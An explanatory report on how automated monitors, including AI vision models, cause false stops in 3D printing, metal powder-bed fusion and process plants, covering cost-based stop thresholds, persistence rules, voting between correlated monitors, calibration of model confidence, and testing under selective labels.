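None of these detectors could reject parts by itself at that escape rate, let alone stop the line. The best could still save some work if the factory sent rejected parts to an inspector and let the rest through. Sharper pictures may help more than a different detector. Doubling the width and height of the pictures raised the share of good parts that PatchCore passed from 40.9% to 60.0%, on average across three datasets, though several other detectors gained little or got worse.

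Pfab and Rothering tested a similar arrangement for solder inspection. They trained a filter to remove false calls before the operator saw them. It had to remove at least 40% of these calls and miss no more than 1% of real defects. Two models met both targets on average in a conventional test, but on later production data they missed between 5% and 15% of the defects. The parts and measurements had changed over time, and the conventional test had mixed older and newer data.

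In one of the later periods, one filter removed 65% of the false calls and missed 8.6% of the defects. If one flag in 100 is a real defect, the filter saves about 750 unnecessary checks for each defect it misses. At ten seconds a check, the factory would save about two hours of work per missed defect, which is not worth it if the defect causes a recall.

*A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) reports that most of its detector's apparent false alarms were faint but real defects that inspectors had missed. That finding comes from the developers' own review, and a second inspection by people who did not know the detector's results would be stronger evidence. Even a real defect may be too slight to justify rejecting the part. The detector also missed 6 of 96 defective parts.

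### Monitoring a metal powder bed

Laser powder bed fusion gives a camera two useful moments in every layer: after the laser has melted the metal, and after the blade, called the recoater, has spread fresh powder. *Multimodal RAG-driven Anomaly Detection and Classification in Laser Powder Bed Fusion* (2025) uses pictures from Oak Ridge National Laboratory taken at both moments. Its long list of anomalies includes these:

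| Anomaly | What the camera may show | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete spreading | Bare or thinly covered areas | The next layer may be uneven |
| Recoater streaking | A line along the blade's path | The blade may be damaged or dragging debris |
| Recoater hopping | Repeated lines across the blade's path | The blade may be hitting a part |
| Super-elevation | Metal standing above the powder | The part may catch the blade |
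| Spatter | Specks of ejected metal on the powder | The laser may not melt them fully |

The camera takes its picture after the powder is spread and before the laser fires, so the machine could respond to bare areas by spreading powder again. A false alarm would then waste a few seconds and a little powder, whereas a long pause can weaken some parts. A raised edge is more urgent, because the next pass of the blade may damage the part and the machine. For problems with heat, *Layer-to-layer Closed-loop Switched Heating and Cooling Control* (2025) explores adjusting the process between layers, which also avoids a stop.

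As in a long plastic print, false alarms add up over a tall build. A part 60 mm tall, printed in layers of 0.03 mm, needs 2,000 layers and 4,000 pictures. If one picture in 1,000 caused a false alarm, the monitor would raise about four false alarms per build.

The problem is greater for sensors that monitor the melt pool, the small spot of liquid metal under the laser. *Machine Learning Modeling for Real-Time Melt Pool Monitoring* (2026) used 1,200 images from one experimental session with one nickel alloy. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 1,200 normal images, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 400. At 1,000 images a second, that would mean two or three false alarms every second.

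Detecting an anomaly in a layer is different from predicting a defect in the finished part. The laser partly remelts the metal below each new layer, so it may close a gap that an earlier picture showed. Other pores form below the surface, where a camera cannot see them. To measure how well alarms predict defects, researchers need to compare both the marked and unmarked layers with X-ray scans of the same part.

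In *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025), researchers deliberately lowered the laser power for up to nine layers on a commercial Renishaw printer. The signal from a light sensor closely matched the size of the reduction. This could help detect a weak laser, but the sensor was meant to track the laser's energy, so the result does not show how well it would predict pores from other causes.

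Combining sensors may help monitors predict the quality of a part more accurately. *Integrating Machine Learning with Multimodal Monitoring System Utilizing Acoustic and Vision Sensing* (2025) cites a system with high-speed cameras, light sensors and microphones that correctly classified 98% of high-quality samples, 93% of medium ones and all low-quality ones. Misclassifying 2% of high-quality samples would be tolerable for choosing which parts to scan, but it could cause far too many false stops if the system judged every layer separately.

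These detection results do not show whether any commercial metal printer stops a build by itself because of such an alarm. Software can record or display an anomaly without being able to control the machine. A buyer should therefore ask which alarms can pause the model, whether the owner can turn them off, and how many past pauses were justified. Until the maker can support its answer to the last question with inspections of the parts, it would be sensible to let the monitor spread powder again and mark doubtful layers, but to pause automatically only when a part is about to hit the blade.

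## Setting the threshold at which the process stops

The right threshold depends on how much harm a false stop would do and how much a missed fault would do, and both depend on the job rather than the detector. A metal printer whose blade is about to hit a part should pause on fairly weak evidence, because the collision could do far more harm than the pause. A plastic printer ten minutes from the end of a job should stop only on much stronger evidence.

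### The break-even probability

Let *F* be the cost of a false stop and *M* the extra loss from letting a real fault run on instead of stopping it. If the probability of a fault is *p*, stopping costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, because a stop is a mistake only when there is no fault. Carrying on costs *p* × *M* on average. Stopping is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

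stop if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false stop spoils a print worth $30. If a real tangle would waste another $10 of plastic and machine time, the printer should stop when the probability of a fault is above 30 / (30 + 10), or 75%. If the tangle could also ruin the print head, the loss from not stopping might be $120, and the threshold falls to 30 / (30 + 120), or 20%. Four out of five stops made right at that threshold would be false, but the owner would break even, because one caught fault saves as much as four false stops waste.

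*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for classifiers in general. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a firm that can't price either one can still use the rule if it knows how many false stops it would accept to prevent one missed fault. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, the library's default threshold of 50% is probably not the best one for a given task. That default suits a process only if *F* and *M* are equal.

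Elkan also warns against measuring the two costs from different starting points. In the 40-hour metal build priced earlier, a missed fault costs $3,500. But when the build is 90% complete, even a justified stop costs $2,900, so letting the fault run on adds only $600. Entering the full $3,500 as *M* would give a threshold of 45% instead of the correct 83%.

The rule assumes that the monitor's score is a true probability, which the firm has to test. Even an accurate score needs correcting if the base rate changes. Elkan gives a formula for this, which is easiest to apply to odds, the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. If a monitor calibrated where 5% of prints fail moves to a workshop where 1% fail, the firm multiplies its odds by (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.05 / 0.95), or about 0.19. A score of 54% then becomes 18%, which is below the 20% threshold. The correction holds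 only if good prints look the same in both workshops and failed prints do too.

A firm can also choose the threshold by testing options on its own records. In *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues replayed past cases and chose the threshold that would have cost least. Their cases were loan applications, traffic fines and unemployment benefits, where an alarm might lead to a phone call rather than a halted machine. With one small exception, these thresholds beat never raising an alarm, always raising one, and using a 50% threshold. But the method needs many past failures, and a careful workshop may have only a few.

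### A threshold that changes during the job

The costs change as a job goes on, so the threshold should too. For the same metal build, the earlier cost sheet gives these thresholds:

| Build complete | Firm scraps stopped builds | Firm resumes after a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 8% |
| 50% | 49% | 12% |
| 90% | 83% | 29% |

A firm that scraps stopped builds and keeps the halfway threshold throughout would make expensive mistakes early on. At the 10% mark, a 30% chance of a fault would not trigger a stop, even though carrying on would cost $900 on average and stopping would cost $350. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues likewise found that changing the threshold as a case progressed could reduce the total cost.

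The threshold should sometimes fall, for example just before a worker inserts a $200 sensor into a half-finished part, because an undetected fault would then waste the sensor too. The threshold also depends on whether someone is available to restart the process. If the metal build pauses in the evening with four hours left and nobody can restart it until morning, the threshold rises from 29% to 58%.

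A monitor that can send a message as well as pause needs two thresholds. In the earlier example, a false stop costs $30 and a fault costs $120. If a message costs $1 of someone's time and leads to a rescue half the time, it saves $60 on average when the fault is real, so it is worth sending once the probability of a fault passes 1 in 60, or about 2%. Pausing now has to be better than sending a message, not just better than doing nothing, which raises the pause threshold from 20% to about 32%. At night, when nobody reads messages, the pause threshold drops back to 20%, unless the longer wait also makes a false stop more expensive.

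The threshold can be much lower still if a person checks each alarm. *A cost model for the economic evaluation of in-situ monitoring tools*, by Colosimo, Cavalli and Grasso, compares a metal printer that abandons a part after any alarm with one that pauses while an operator looks at the data. It assumes that the operator's check takes ten minutes, costs about €8 and is always right. With the paper's prices for an aerospace bracket, abandoning a part halfway through wastes about €470 if the part is good and saves about €360 if it is faulty. Abandoning it automatically is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of a fault is above about 57%, but calling the operator is worthwhile above about 2%. The paper also reports that operators usually switch off monitors with many false alarms, so 2% is probably too low in practice.

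### Repeated checks

A monitor doesn't decide just once whether to stop. In a 20-hour print with one frame a minute, it makes 1,200 checks. If each check of a good print has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

A detector that is right about 99.9% of normal frames would therefore stop most good prints if a single alarm were enough. If errors were independent from frame to frame, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the chance of a false stop to one in a billion at any given point and about one in a million over the whole print.

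But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused a false alarm in one frame is likely to cause another in the next. Suppose each false alarm has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame, while the overall rate stays at 0.1% of frames. False alarms then come in episodes that last five frames on average, and 64% of episodes (0.8 × 0.8) last at least three frames.

| Behaviour of false alarms | Chance of a false stop after one alarm | Chance of a false stop after three in a row |
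|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | About one in a million |
| 80% chance of recurring | 21% | 14% |

Clustering makes the single-alarm rule look better, because the same number of bad frames falls into fewer episodes. It also removes most of the benefit of the persistence rule, which now prevents only about a third of the false stops. The persistence rule would have to require 16 alarms in a row to bring the risk below 1%.

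False alarms in practice can cluster even more strongly. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) reports on phone software that detects sounds of distress. One volunteer's phone raised 304 false alarms in 57 hours, but only 20 remained when the software ignored repeats for 30 minutes after an alarm. Another phone's count fell from 1,197 to 14. Ignoring repeats works well when an alarm only sends a message, but it can't prevent a false stop, because the first alarm has already stopped the process.

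### The price of waiting

A persistence rule also delays justified stops. At one frame a minute, a detector that recognises a real tangle in every frame takes two minutes longer to raise three alarms in a row than to raise one. If it recognises the tangle in 70% of frames, independently each time, the first alarm comes after 1.4 frames on average and the third in a row after 6.4, so the rule adds about five minutes. The delay grows as detection gets less reliable, because a missed frame resets the count, and at 50% the rule adds 12 minutes.

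The break-even rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but the monitor can also wait a minute and check again. *F* / (*F* + *M*) is therefore the lowest probability at which stopping can make sense, and a higher threshold is often better when more checks are coming. If another minute of tangling wastes a few cents of plastic, it may be worth waiting for the next frame. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tried delays of up to seven consecutive events and found that a delay could lower the total cost.

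A counter that rises with each suspicious check and falls with each normal one is more forgiving than a rule that requires an unbroken run of suspicious checks. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (2020) uses such a counter in a detector of messages from rogue devices on an aircraft's data line. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 40% of genuine messages, requiring the counter to reach 50 would make a false alarm on a ten-hour flight very unlikely. With a limit of 100 and a detector that recognised only 60% of rogue messages, detection would still take two seconds, because about 610 messages arrive every second. But the calculation treats errors as independent. If interference caused the detector to flag every message, the counter would reach 50 in less than a tenth of a second.

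Counters of this kind treat every alarm alike. A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, also takes account of how strong each alarm is:

new total = old total + score − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

The allowance is slightly more than a typical score on a normal frame, so these frames pull the total back towards zero. The monitor acts when the total passes a limit. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) explains how to choose this limit from a desired false-alarm rate. That rate is one divided by the average number of checks between false alarms. If a workshop accepts one false stop in every 25 good prints, and each print has 1,200 frames, it needs an average of 30,000 frames between false alarms.

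A workshop can compare such rules fairly by adjusting them to miss the same share of faults, then comparing their false alarms and delays. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) does this for faulty sensors in a network. It counts an alarm that comes before the fault begins as false, even if the sensor fails later. By that standard, a stop in the second hour of a print is false if the nozzle would not have started to clog until the tenth.

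The longest acceptable delay depends on how fast the fault does harm. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) describes how engineers worked out that delay for steam pipes at a British refinery. Sprayed water normally keeps the steam at 230 °C, and the old pipes are designed for 280 °C. If part of the water supply fails, the ordinary controls may be able to compensate, but an automatic safety shutdown, or trip, could cut off the steam before they have time.

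PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* describes a trip that engineers gave two set points. At 280 °C, a timer starts, and the system shuts down only if the steam is still too hot after five minutes. At 400 °C, the system shuts down immediately. In a simulation with no help from the controls, the pipe wall passed its limit about six minutes and 12 seconds after the timer started. The five-minute delay therefore leaves about 72 seconds for the sensor, logic and valve, which together need an estimated 15 to 60 seconds.

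A camera monitor could use the same pattern, pausing at once on a very high score but on a moderate score only if it persists. Waiting several minutes usually does little harm when the fault is a tangle of plastic. For a raised edge in a metal build, waiting for three pictures in a row could take too long, because the blade passes over the part before every new layer. Taking pictures more often shortens the wait, but it also makes the monitor more likely to repeat the same mistake from one picture to the next.

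### How process plants handle spurious trips

Chemical plants and refineries have long dealt with false stops. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* divides them into three levels. In a spurious operation, one element of a safety system, such as a sensor or valve, activates without a real demand. In a spurious trip, the system carries out its safety function without one, and in a spurious shutdown, all or part of the process stops. For a camera monitor, these levels correspond roughly to a false detection, a false stop command and a halted machine. Recording each level separately would show how many false detections the persistence rule filters out.

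A trip can come from a failed sensor or from a working sensor that responds to the wrong thing. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detector that reacts to reflected sunlight. They treat a welding flame as a different case, because the flame is real but nobody meant the system to respond to it. Scraps of an old print on a printer's bed are like the welding flame, since the detector correctly recognises loose plastic but the current job is fine.

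Fail-safe design causes further stops. Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen (2016) point out in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* that most safety systems also shut the process down when certain components fail or the power goes out. If its camera fails, a monitor that only protects a print should normally send a message and let the print continue.

The first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these systems, required a plant to specify a maximum allowable rate of spurious (false) trips before designing a safety system (IEC, 2003). The 2016 edition, *Functional safety* (IEC, 2016), requires a maximum for each safety function, according to Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020). Ye adds that engineers often neglect this requirement because they concentrate on the chance that the system will fail when needed, and the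 standard gives no formula for the trip rate.

The 2003 edition also requires the plant to specify how operators reset the safety system after a shutdown, how they clear any bypass, and any special procedures for starting and restarting the system. A buyer of a camera monitor could sensibly ask for the same specifications, and for a maximum false-stop rate as well as the minimum recall. The monitor would not necessarily qualify as a safety system. For one class of safety controllers, the 2003 edition requires an assessment showing that the system does not use artificial intelligence.

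False trips matter for safety as well as production because stopping and restarting a plant is dangerous. A safety digest from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry estimate that incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. That estimate draws on loss data published in 1992, but the digest also cites a 2010 study in which half of refinery incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

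In one of the accidents the digest describes, about 1,200 gallons of a chemical stayed in a column in Mississippi that had been shut down for five weeks. Steam leaking through closed valves heated the chemical until it exploded, injuring three workers. The digest doesn't attribute this or its other two accidents to a false trip, but every false trip adds an unnecessary shutdown and restart. Ye adds that false trips make people intervene more often, which gives them more chances to make mistakes, and may lead them to stop trusting the system and bypass it. For a hazardous process, *F* must therefore include the danger the stop itself creates.

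### Voting between monitors

Plants often reduce errors by installing several channels, each with its own sensor, and setting how many must agree before the process stops. Ye uses two shutdown valves on one pipeline to illustrate the difficulty. Either valve can stop the flow, so the plant is protected even if one sticks open, but the flow also stops if either one closes when it shouldn't.

Suppose each channel misses 10% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of good jobs. The table shows the results when the channels' errors are independent, and when half of each channel's errors have a cause that affects all the channels at once.

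| Channels that must agree | Missed faults, independent errors | False stops, independent errors | Missed faults, half of errors shared | False stops, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| One of two | 1% | 4% | 5.3% | 3% |
| Two of two | 19% | 0.04% | 14.7% | 1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.12% | 5.8% | 1% |

With two channels, the designer has to choose which error to reduce. If either channel can stop the process, missed faults become rare but false stops nearly double. Requiring both to agree nearly doubles missed faults and almost eliminates false stops. With three channels and a majority vote, both error rates fall.

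If 50 of 1,000 jobs have faults, a false stop costs $30 and a missed fault costs an extra $120, one channel's errors cost about $1,170 in total. Using two channels costs nearly the same, whether the process stops when either signals a fault or only when both do, because each arrangement reduces the cost of one type of error but raises the cost of the other. Two-of-three voting reduces the total to about $200 if the channels' errors are independent, but only to about $640 if half of them are shared. These totals don't include the cost of the extra channels.

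Engineers call a failure that affects several channels together a common-cause failure. Ye's formula for the spurious trip rate of a two-of-three system shows how important such failures are:

trip rate = 6 × (1 − *β*)² × *λ*² × *D* + *β* × *λ*

Here *λ* is the rate at which one channel trips by mistake, *β* is the share of those failures with a common cause, and *D* is the average repair time. The first part of the formula covers two separate failures that overlap, and the second covers common causes. Suppose each channel trips by mistake once in ten years, a repair takes three days, and 10% of failures have a common cause. The system will trip by mistake about once in 96 years. Without common causes, it would do so only about once in 2,000 years, so common causes account for nearly all the false trips.

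### When AI models make the same mistakes

Similar AI models probably share a much larger part of their errors than well-separated pressure sensors do. Two cameras above the same print both capture the gyroid infill, and two detectors trained on similar pictures may both misclassify it as a tangle. AEGIS, the pipette monitor described earlier, in effect uses one-of-three voting, but its three judgements come from the same model, pictures and prompt, so they are unlikely to be independent.

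The clearest measurements of shared errors come from language models that answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. This was more common among related models and among more accurate ones. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to almost every question that both got wrong. Buying from two vendors therefore doesn't guarantee that the models' errors will be independent, and replacing both models with better ones may reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion they share.

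*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

A larger panel doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and took the majority answer. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Weaker models in the panel account for part of the gap between the majority and the best model. Still, 15 independent voters, each right 75% of the time, would produce a correct majority on about 98% of yes-or-no questions.

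These studies don't measure how often two printer cameras make the same mistake, but a workshop can. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one is wrong. The equivalent for two monitors is the share of good jobs flagged by at least one monitor that both flag. For monitors with a 2% false-alarm rate, this share would be about 1% if their errors were independent and about 34% if half their errors were shared. A log of 1,000 good jobs should be enough to tell these apart, since 30 to 40 of them would have at least one false alarm.

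If the overlap is large, a different kind of sensor will help more than another camera. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires plants to consider whether their layers of protection are independent, diverse and physically separate. It gives the example of a blockage that could disable both a relief valve and a sensor. Similarly, poor light can impair every camera in a room with a printer, but it doesn't affect a sensor that measures filament flow.

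Different sensors also detect different faults. A filament sensor may detect a clog long before a camera can see it, but may miss an object that has come loose while the nozzle keeps laying down plastic at the normal rate. If the printer stopped only when both sensor and camera agreed, it would miss faults that only one of them can detect. It should therefore require agreement only for faults that both can detect. For other faults, each sensor needs its own threshold, based on the harm that the fault and a false stop would each cause.

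## Testing the monitor and keeping it calibrated

A threshold calculated from costs is only as reliable as the monitor's scores, so a firm has to start testing the monitor on its own machines before the monitor can stop anything.

### From recordings to real stops

The cheapest way to test the monitor is to replay recorded jobs. *Backtesting an inspection*, a vendor's blog post, describes running the complete inspection offline on images of items whose condition is already known. The firm can try many thresholds this way without losing any production time.

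Replay makes the monitor look more accurate than it is if the recordings overlap with those used to develop it. The draft *Annex 22* on AI in medicine factories, from the international inspectorates' group PIC/S, would generally bar the people who train a model from access to its test data. For a printer, all frames from one print should go either into training or into the test, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Setty and colleagues took a similar precaution with AEGIS, the pipette monitor, by scoring each plate with a model built only from other plates.

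In replay, the recorded machine keeps running whatever the monitor decides, so replay can't test the stop itself or any conditions that nobody recorded. The next stage is shadow mode, in which the monitor runs beside the live process and logs what it would have done. Matroid, which sells inspection software, says a few shifts are enough to calculate error rates and to expose practical problems, such as glare at certain times of day or condensation on the lens. But a few shifts may include no real faults. Someone also has to inspect the jobs that raised no alarm, or missed faults will go uncounted.

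In the third stage, the monitor may pause cheap jobs. This tests whether the heaters stay on after an alarm, how long the machine waits for someone, and whether resumed jobs turn out well. The cheap jobs should resemble the expensive ones, because a monitor tested for a month on white ornaments may still misjudge a black part with gyroid infill.

The firm can then extend the monitor's authority one kind of job at a time. PIC/S would have firms set the pass mark before the test, with a separate mark for each subgroup if necessary. The mark would have to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so a workshop first has to measure how many failures its staff catch without the monitor.

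### Checking and correcting the scores

To check calibration, the firm groups past jobs by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its jobs that failed. The invented figures below cover 1,000 prints from shadow mode, using each print's highest score.

| Average score | Prints | Real failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 850 | 34 | 4% |
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
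| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

When the monitor reports a 90% chance of a fault, only 60% of those prints have one. If a false stop is three times as bad as a missed fault, stopping is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 75%, so this monitor would stop prints that it should let run. The 60% figure comes from only 50 prints in the top confidence group, so the true share with faults could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

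Researchers often reduce such a table to the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 9.6 percentage points, but the gap is 30 points at the scores where the monitor acts. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of models that match pictures to descriptions, relies mainly on plots because, unlike the average, they show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident at each score.

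The simplest correction replaces each score with the share that failed in its group. With less data, a smooth curve is safer. Platt scaling fits one with two constants, *a* and *b*, and works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

corrected log-odds = *a* × original log-odds + *b*

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = −1.35, scores of 10%, 50% and 90% become about 4%, 21% and 60%. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, sets *b* to zero, so it would leave a score of 50% unchanged and could not correct this monitor properly.

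The firm should fit the constants on some of the prints and check them on the rest, because a curve usually fits the data it was built from better than new data. Both methods can bring the scores closer to the share of prints that turn out bad. But they keep the scores in the same order, so they cannot separate good prints from bad ones if the monitor gives both similar scores.

### Confidence figures from vision-language models

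A vision-language model's confidence can be taken from the number it writes when asked how sure it is, or from the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two measures on 100 photographs of food, both in their original form and degraded by blur, glare, poor light and other effects. For one of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, average stated confidence was between 87% and 90% in every condition. It was still 87% on very dim pictures, although the model's accuracy had fallen from 99% to 22%, about what guessing among four options would give.

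The model's internal probability was more useful than its stated confidence. In heavy glare, a right answer had a higher internal probability than a wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 69% for stated confidence, though the comparison rests on only 13 wrong answers. In very dim pictures, the internal probability was also close to chance. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear pictures, reduced the calibration error in most conditions but increased it in the dimmest ones. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of the picture before the model receives it.

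Stated confidence looked well calibrated on the clear pictures only because nearly every answer was right. Similarly, in a workshop with few failures, a monitor that gave every good print the same low score would pass a calibration check, so the firm should also check that failed prints score higher than good ones.

Tests on robots found similar overconfidence. *VISOR* (2026) had two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether simulated robot arms had completed their tasks. When the task was to move one object near another, the reported precision and recall imply that Gemini passed about 57% of failed runs, while GPT-4.1 rejected about 75% of successful ones. Yet the models gave their verdicts an average internal probability of about 98% for GPT-4.1 and 99.99% for Gemini, and scores this close together leave little room to set a threshold.

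In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) replayed 25 recordings of mobile robots to three general-purpose models. Qwen tended to be more confident when it was right, whereas InternVL was often more confident when it was wrong. But no model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames in any configuration, so Qwen would not have been a usable emergency monitor despite its better confidence figures. InternVL still gave the better early warnings in several configurations, which is a reason to test the timing of warnings separately.

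Some monitors would have to read instruments. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on pictures of real industrial gauges, and the best model got both the value and the unit right only 25.7% of the time. Models gave many wrong readings with high confidence, and often gave a reading when the picture did not show enough to support one.

The text in the prompt can also distort the score. In one example from *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B put the probability of a defect in a visibly chipped bottle at 98.8%, but at only 10.7% when a caption denied the chip. A firm should be wary of feeding such a monitor the machine's status messages, since "print normal" might have the same effect as the false caption.

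Calibration varies widely even among large models. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test on chest X-rays, the calibration error of stated confidence was 11 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 41 for GPT-5.1. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers to research questions and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when its inputs were clean. Neither test involved a factory or a printer, so a buyer can't assume the same figures apply there. But the results show that a model's general ability is a poor guide to its calibration.

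### How many jobs a claim needs

A monitor that made no false stops in 200 good jobs may still have a false-stop rate of 1.5%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false stops in *n* independent jobs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives a simple upper limit:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / *n*

To show that a monitor stops fewer than one good job in 1,000, a firm needs about 3,000 good jobs without a false stop. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. At five jobs a day, 3,000 jobs take 600 days on one printer, or 60 days on ten similar ones. A single false stop raises the requirement to about 4,700 jobs.

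Many firms don't need such a strong claim. Suppose 1% of prints fail, the monitor catches 90% of failures, a false stop costs $30 and a missed fault costs $120. The monitor then saves about $1.08 per print before counting false stops, so it saves money overall if it stops fewer than about 3.6% of good prints. A test of about 85 good prints with no false stops would support a rate below that limit. A vendor that promises one false stop in 1,000 jobs should be able to produce far more evidence.

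*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) cautions that a real detector's errors may persist from one moment to the next, so test evidence should be counted in jobs rather than frames. Three thousand clean frames from three prints are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 3,000. Even whole jobs may not be fully independent if they all make the same part from the same reel of plastic.

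Recall is harder to establish, because only faulty jobs count towards it. A monitor that caught all of 30 failures could still miss up to 10% of failures. A workshop where 1% of prints fail would need 3,000 prints to collect those 30. Testing on recorded failures and planted faults can speed this up, though planted faults are often easier to detect than real ones.

### Why false stops are hard to count

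Once the monitor can stop jobs, nobody sees how the stopped jobs would have ended. A slightly curled edge on a 3D print might have caught the nozzle an hour later or flattened out under the next layer. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that testing a model only on the observed cases can bias estimates of its performance.

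Retraining makes the problem worse. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat of the payments company Stripe describes a fraud detector that blocked suspicious payments. A year later, a new model built the same way looked much worse in testing, because the blocked payments had left no outcomes to learn from. A print monitor that halts every obvious tangle would likewise leave few of them among the finished prints.

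One remedy is to inspect the stopped work. This causes no further loss of production, but the inspector has to guess how the job would have turned out and may be swayed by knowing that the monitor raised an alarm. Showing the inspector only pictures from before the stop, mixed with pictures from uninterrupted jobs, can help reduce this bias. The 2026 paper on selective labels similarly uses expert judgement for cardiac arrest patients whose recovery nobody could observe. It keeps these cases separate from those with known outcomes, and a firm should likewise report inspectors' guesses separately from confirmed faults.

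Delaying the stop gives firmer evidence of whether an alarm was correct. The monitor logs the time of its alarm but waits ten minutes, or until the next layer, before stopping the process, while someone checks whether the fault grows. The firm pays for any extra damage, so this method suits only faults that develop slowly. But if the delay is too short for a slow clog to show, a correct alarm may look false.

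The least biased method is to let a random share of alarmed jobs run to the end. In Manapat's worked example, the system scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 above its threshold, but lets 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so precision is about 80%. Each of the 4,000 represents 20 payments, so about 80,000 payments above the threshold are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below it, so recall is about 89%.

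Manapat prefers to let more cases through near the threshold, where the outcome is least certain, and very few at the highest scores, within a fixed budget for losses. Each observed case then counts as one divided by its chance of getting through. Applied to invented figures for 100 alarms on cheap prints:

| Score | Alarms | Share left to run | Prints observed | Failures observed | Estimated failures among all alarms |
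|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 60 | 50% | 30 | 12 | 24 |
| Very high | 40 | 10% | 4 | 4 | 40 |

The estimated precision is 64%. Without the weights, it would be 16 out of 34, or 47%. The estimate is rough because a single good print among the four with very high scores would have lowered it by ten percentage points. If a missed fault wastes $10 and a false stop wastes $30, the 16 failures cost $160, but letting the 18 good prints finish saved $540. The workshop should raise its threshold.

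The firm has to choose the jobs at random, since an operator would tend to spare those that look healthy. It should exclude any alarm that might mean injury, fire or a damaged machine, but it will then learn little about those alarms. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if people always block a certain kind of case, a model can only extrapolate to it. The firm therefore has to use inspection and planted faults to check the alarms it excludes.

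None of these remedies finds faults in jobs that raised no alarm. To find those, the firm still has to inspect finished work, and a weak layer may not show until the part breaks. Stripe waited about 60 days for customers to dispute payments before it treated the outcomes as known, and a manufacturer may need to wait longer.

### Signs of drift

A change in the alarm rate is the easiest sign of drift to see, but it may also reflect real faults, as Gusev and colleagues found with their chromatography instruments. Before adjusting the threshold, the firm should break the alarms down by machine, material and time of day and inspect some of the work. It should investigate a sudden fall as carefully as a rise, because a fogged lens can stop a monitor from raising alarms.

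PIC/S would require regular checks of the model's performance and of whether its inputs still resemble those it was designed for. For a camera, simple measures are brightness, sharpness and the position of a fixed mark in the frame. These matter because a model's confidence may not drop when the picture deteriorates, as happened with Ferdous's dim photographs. PIC/S also suggests that the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Some monitors adapt to new conditions on their own. AEGIS, for example, calibrates on the first wells of each run. Such monitors still need an outside check in case the starting samples are faulty.

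Planted faults provide that check. Factories call a deliberately defective test part a red rabbit. *Vision Validation*, a webinar sponsored by the camera maker Cognex, proposes running a fixed set of good and bad images through the system instead. Images are quicker and test the model consistently, but only a physical part also tests the lens, the lamp and the stop command. A sensible routine would use images every day and a real part every week or after maintenance.

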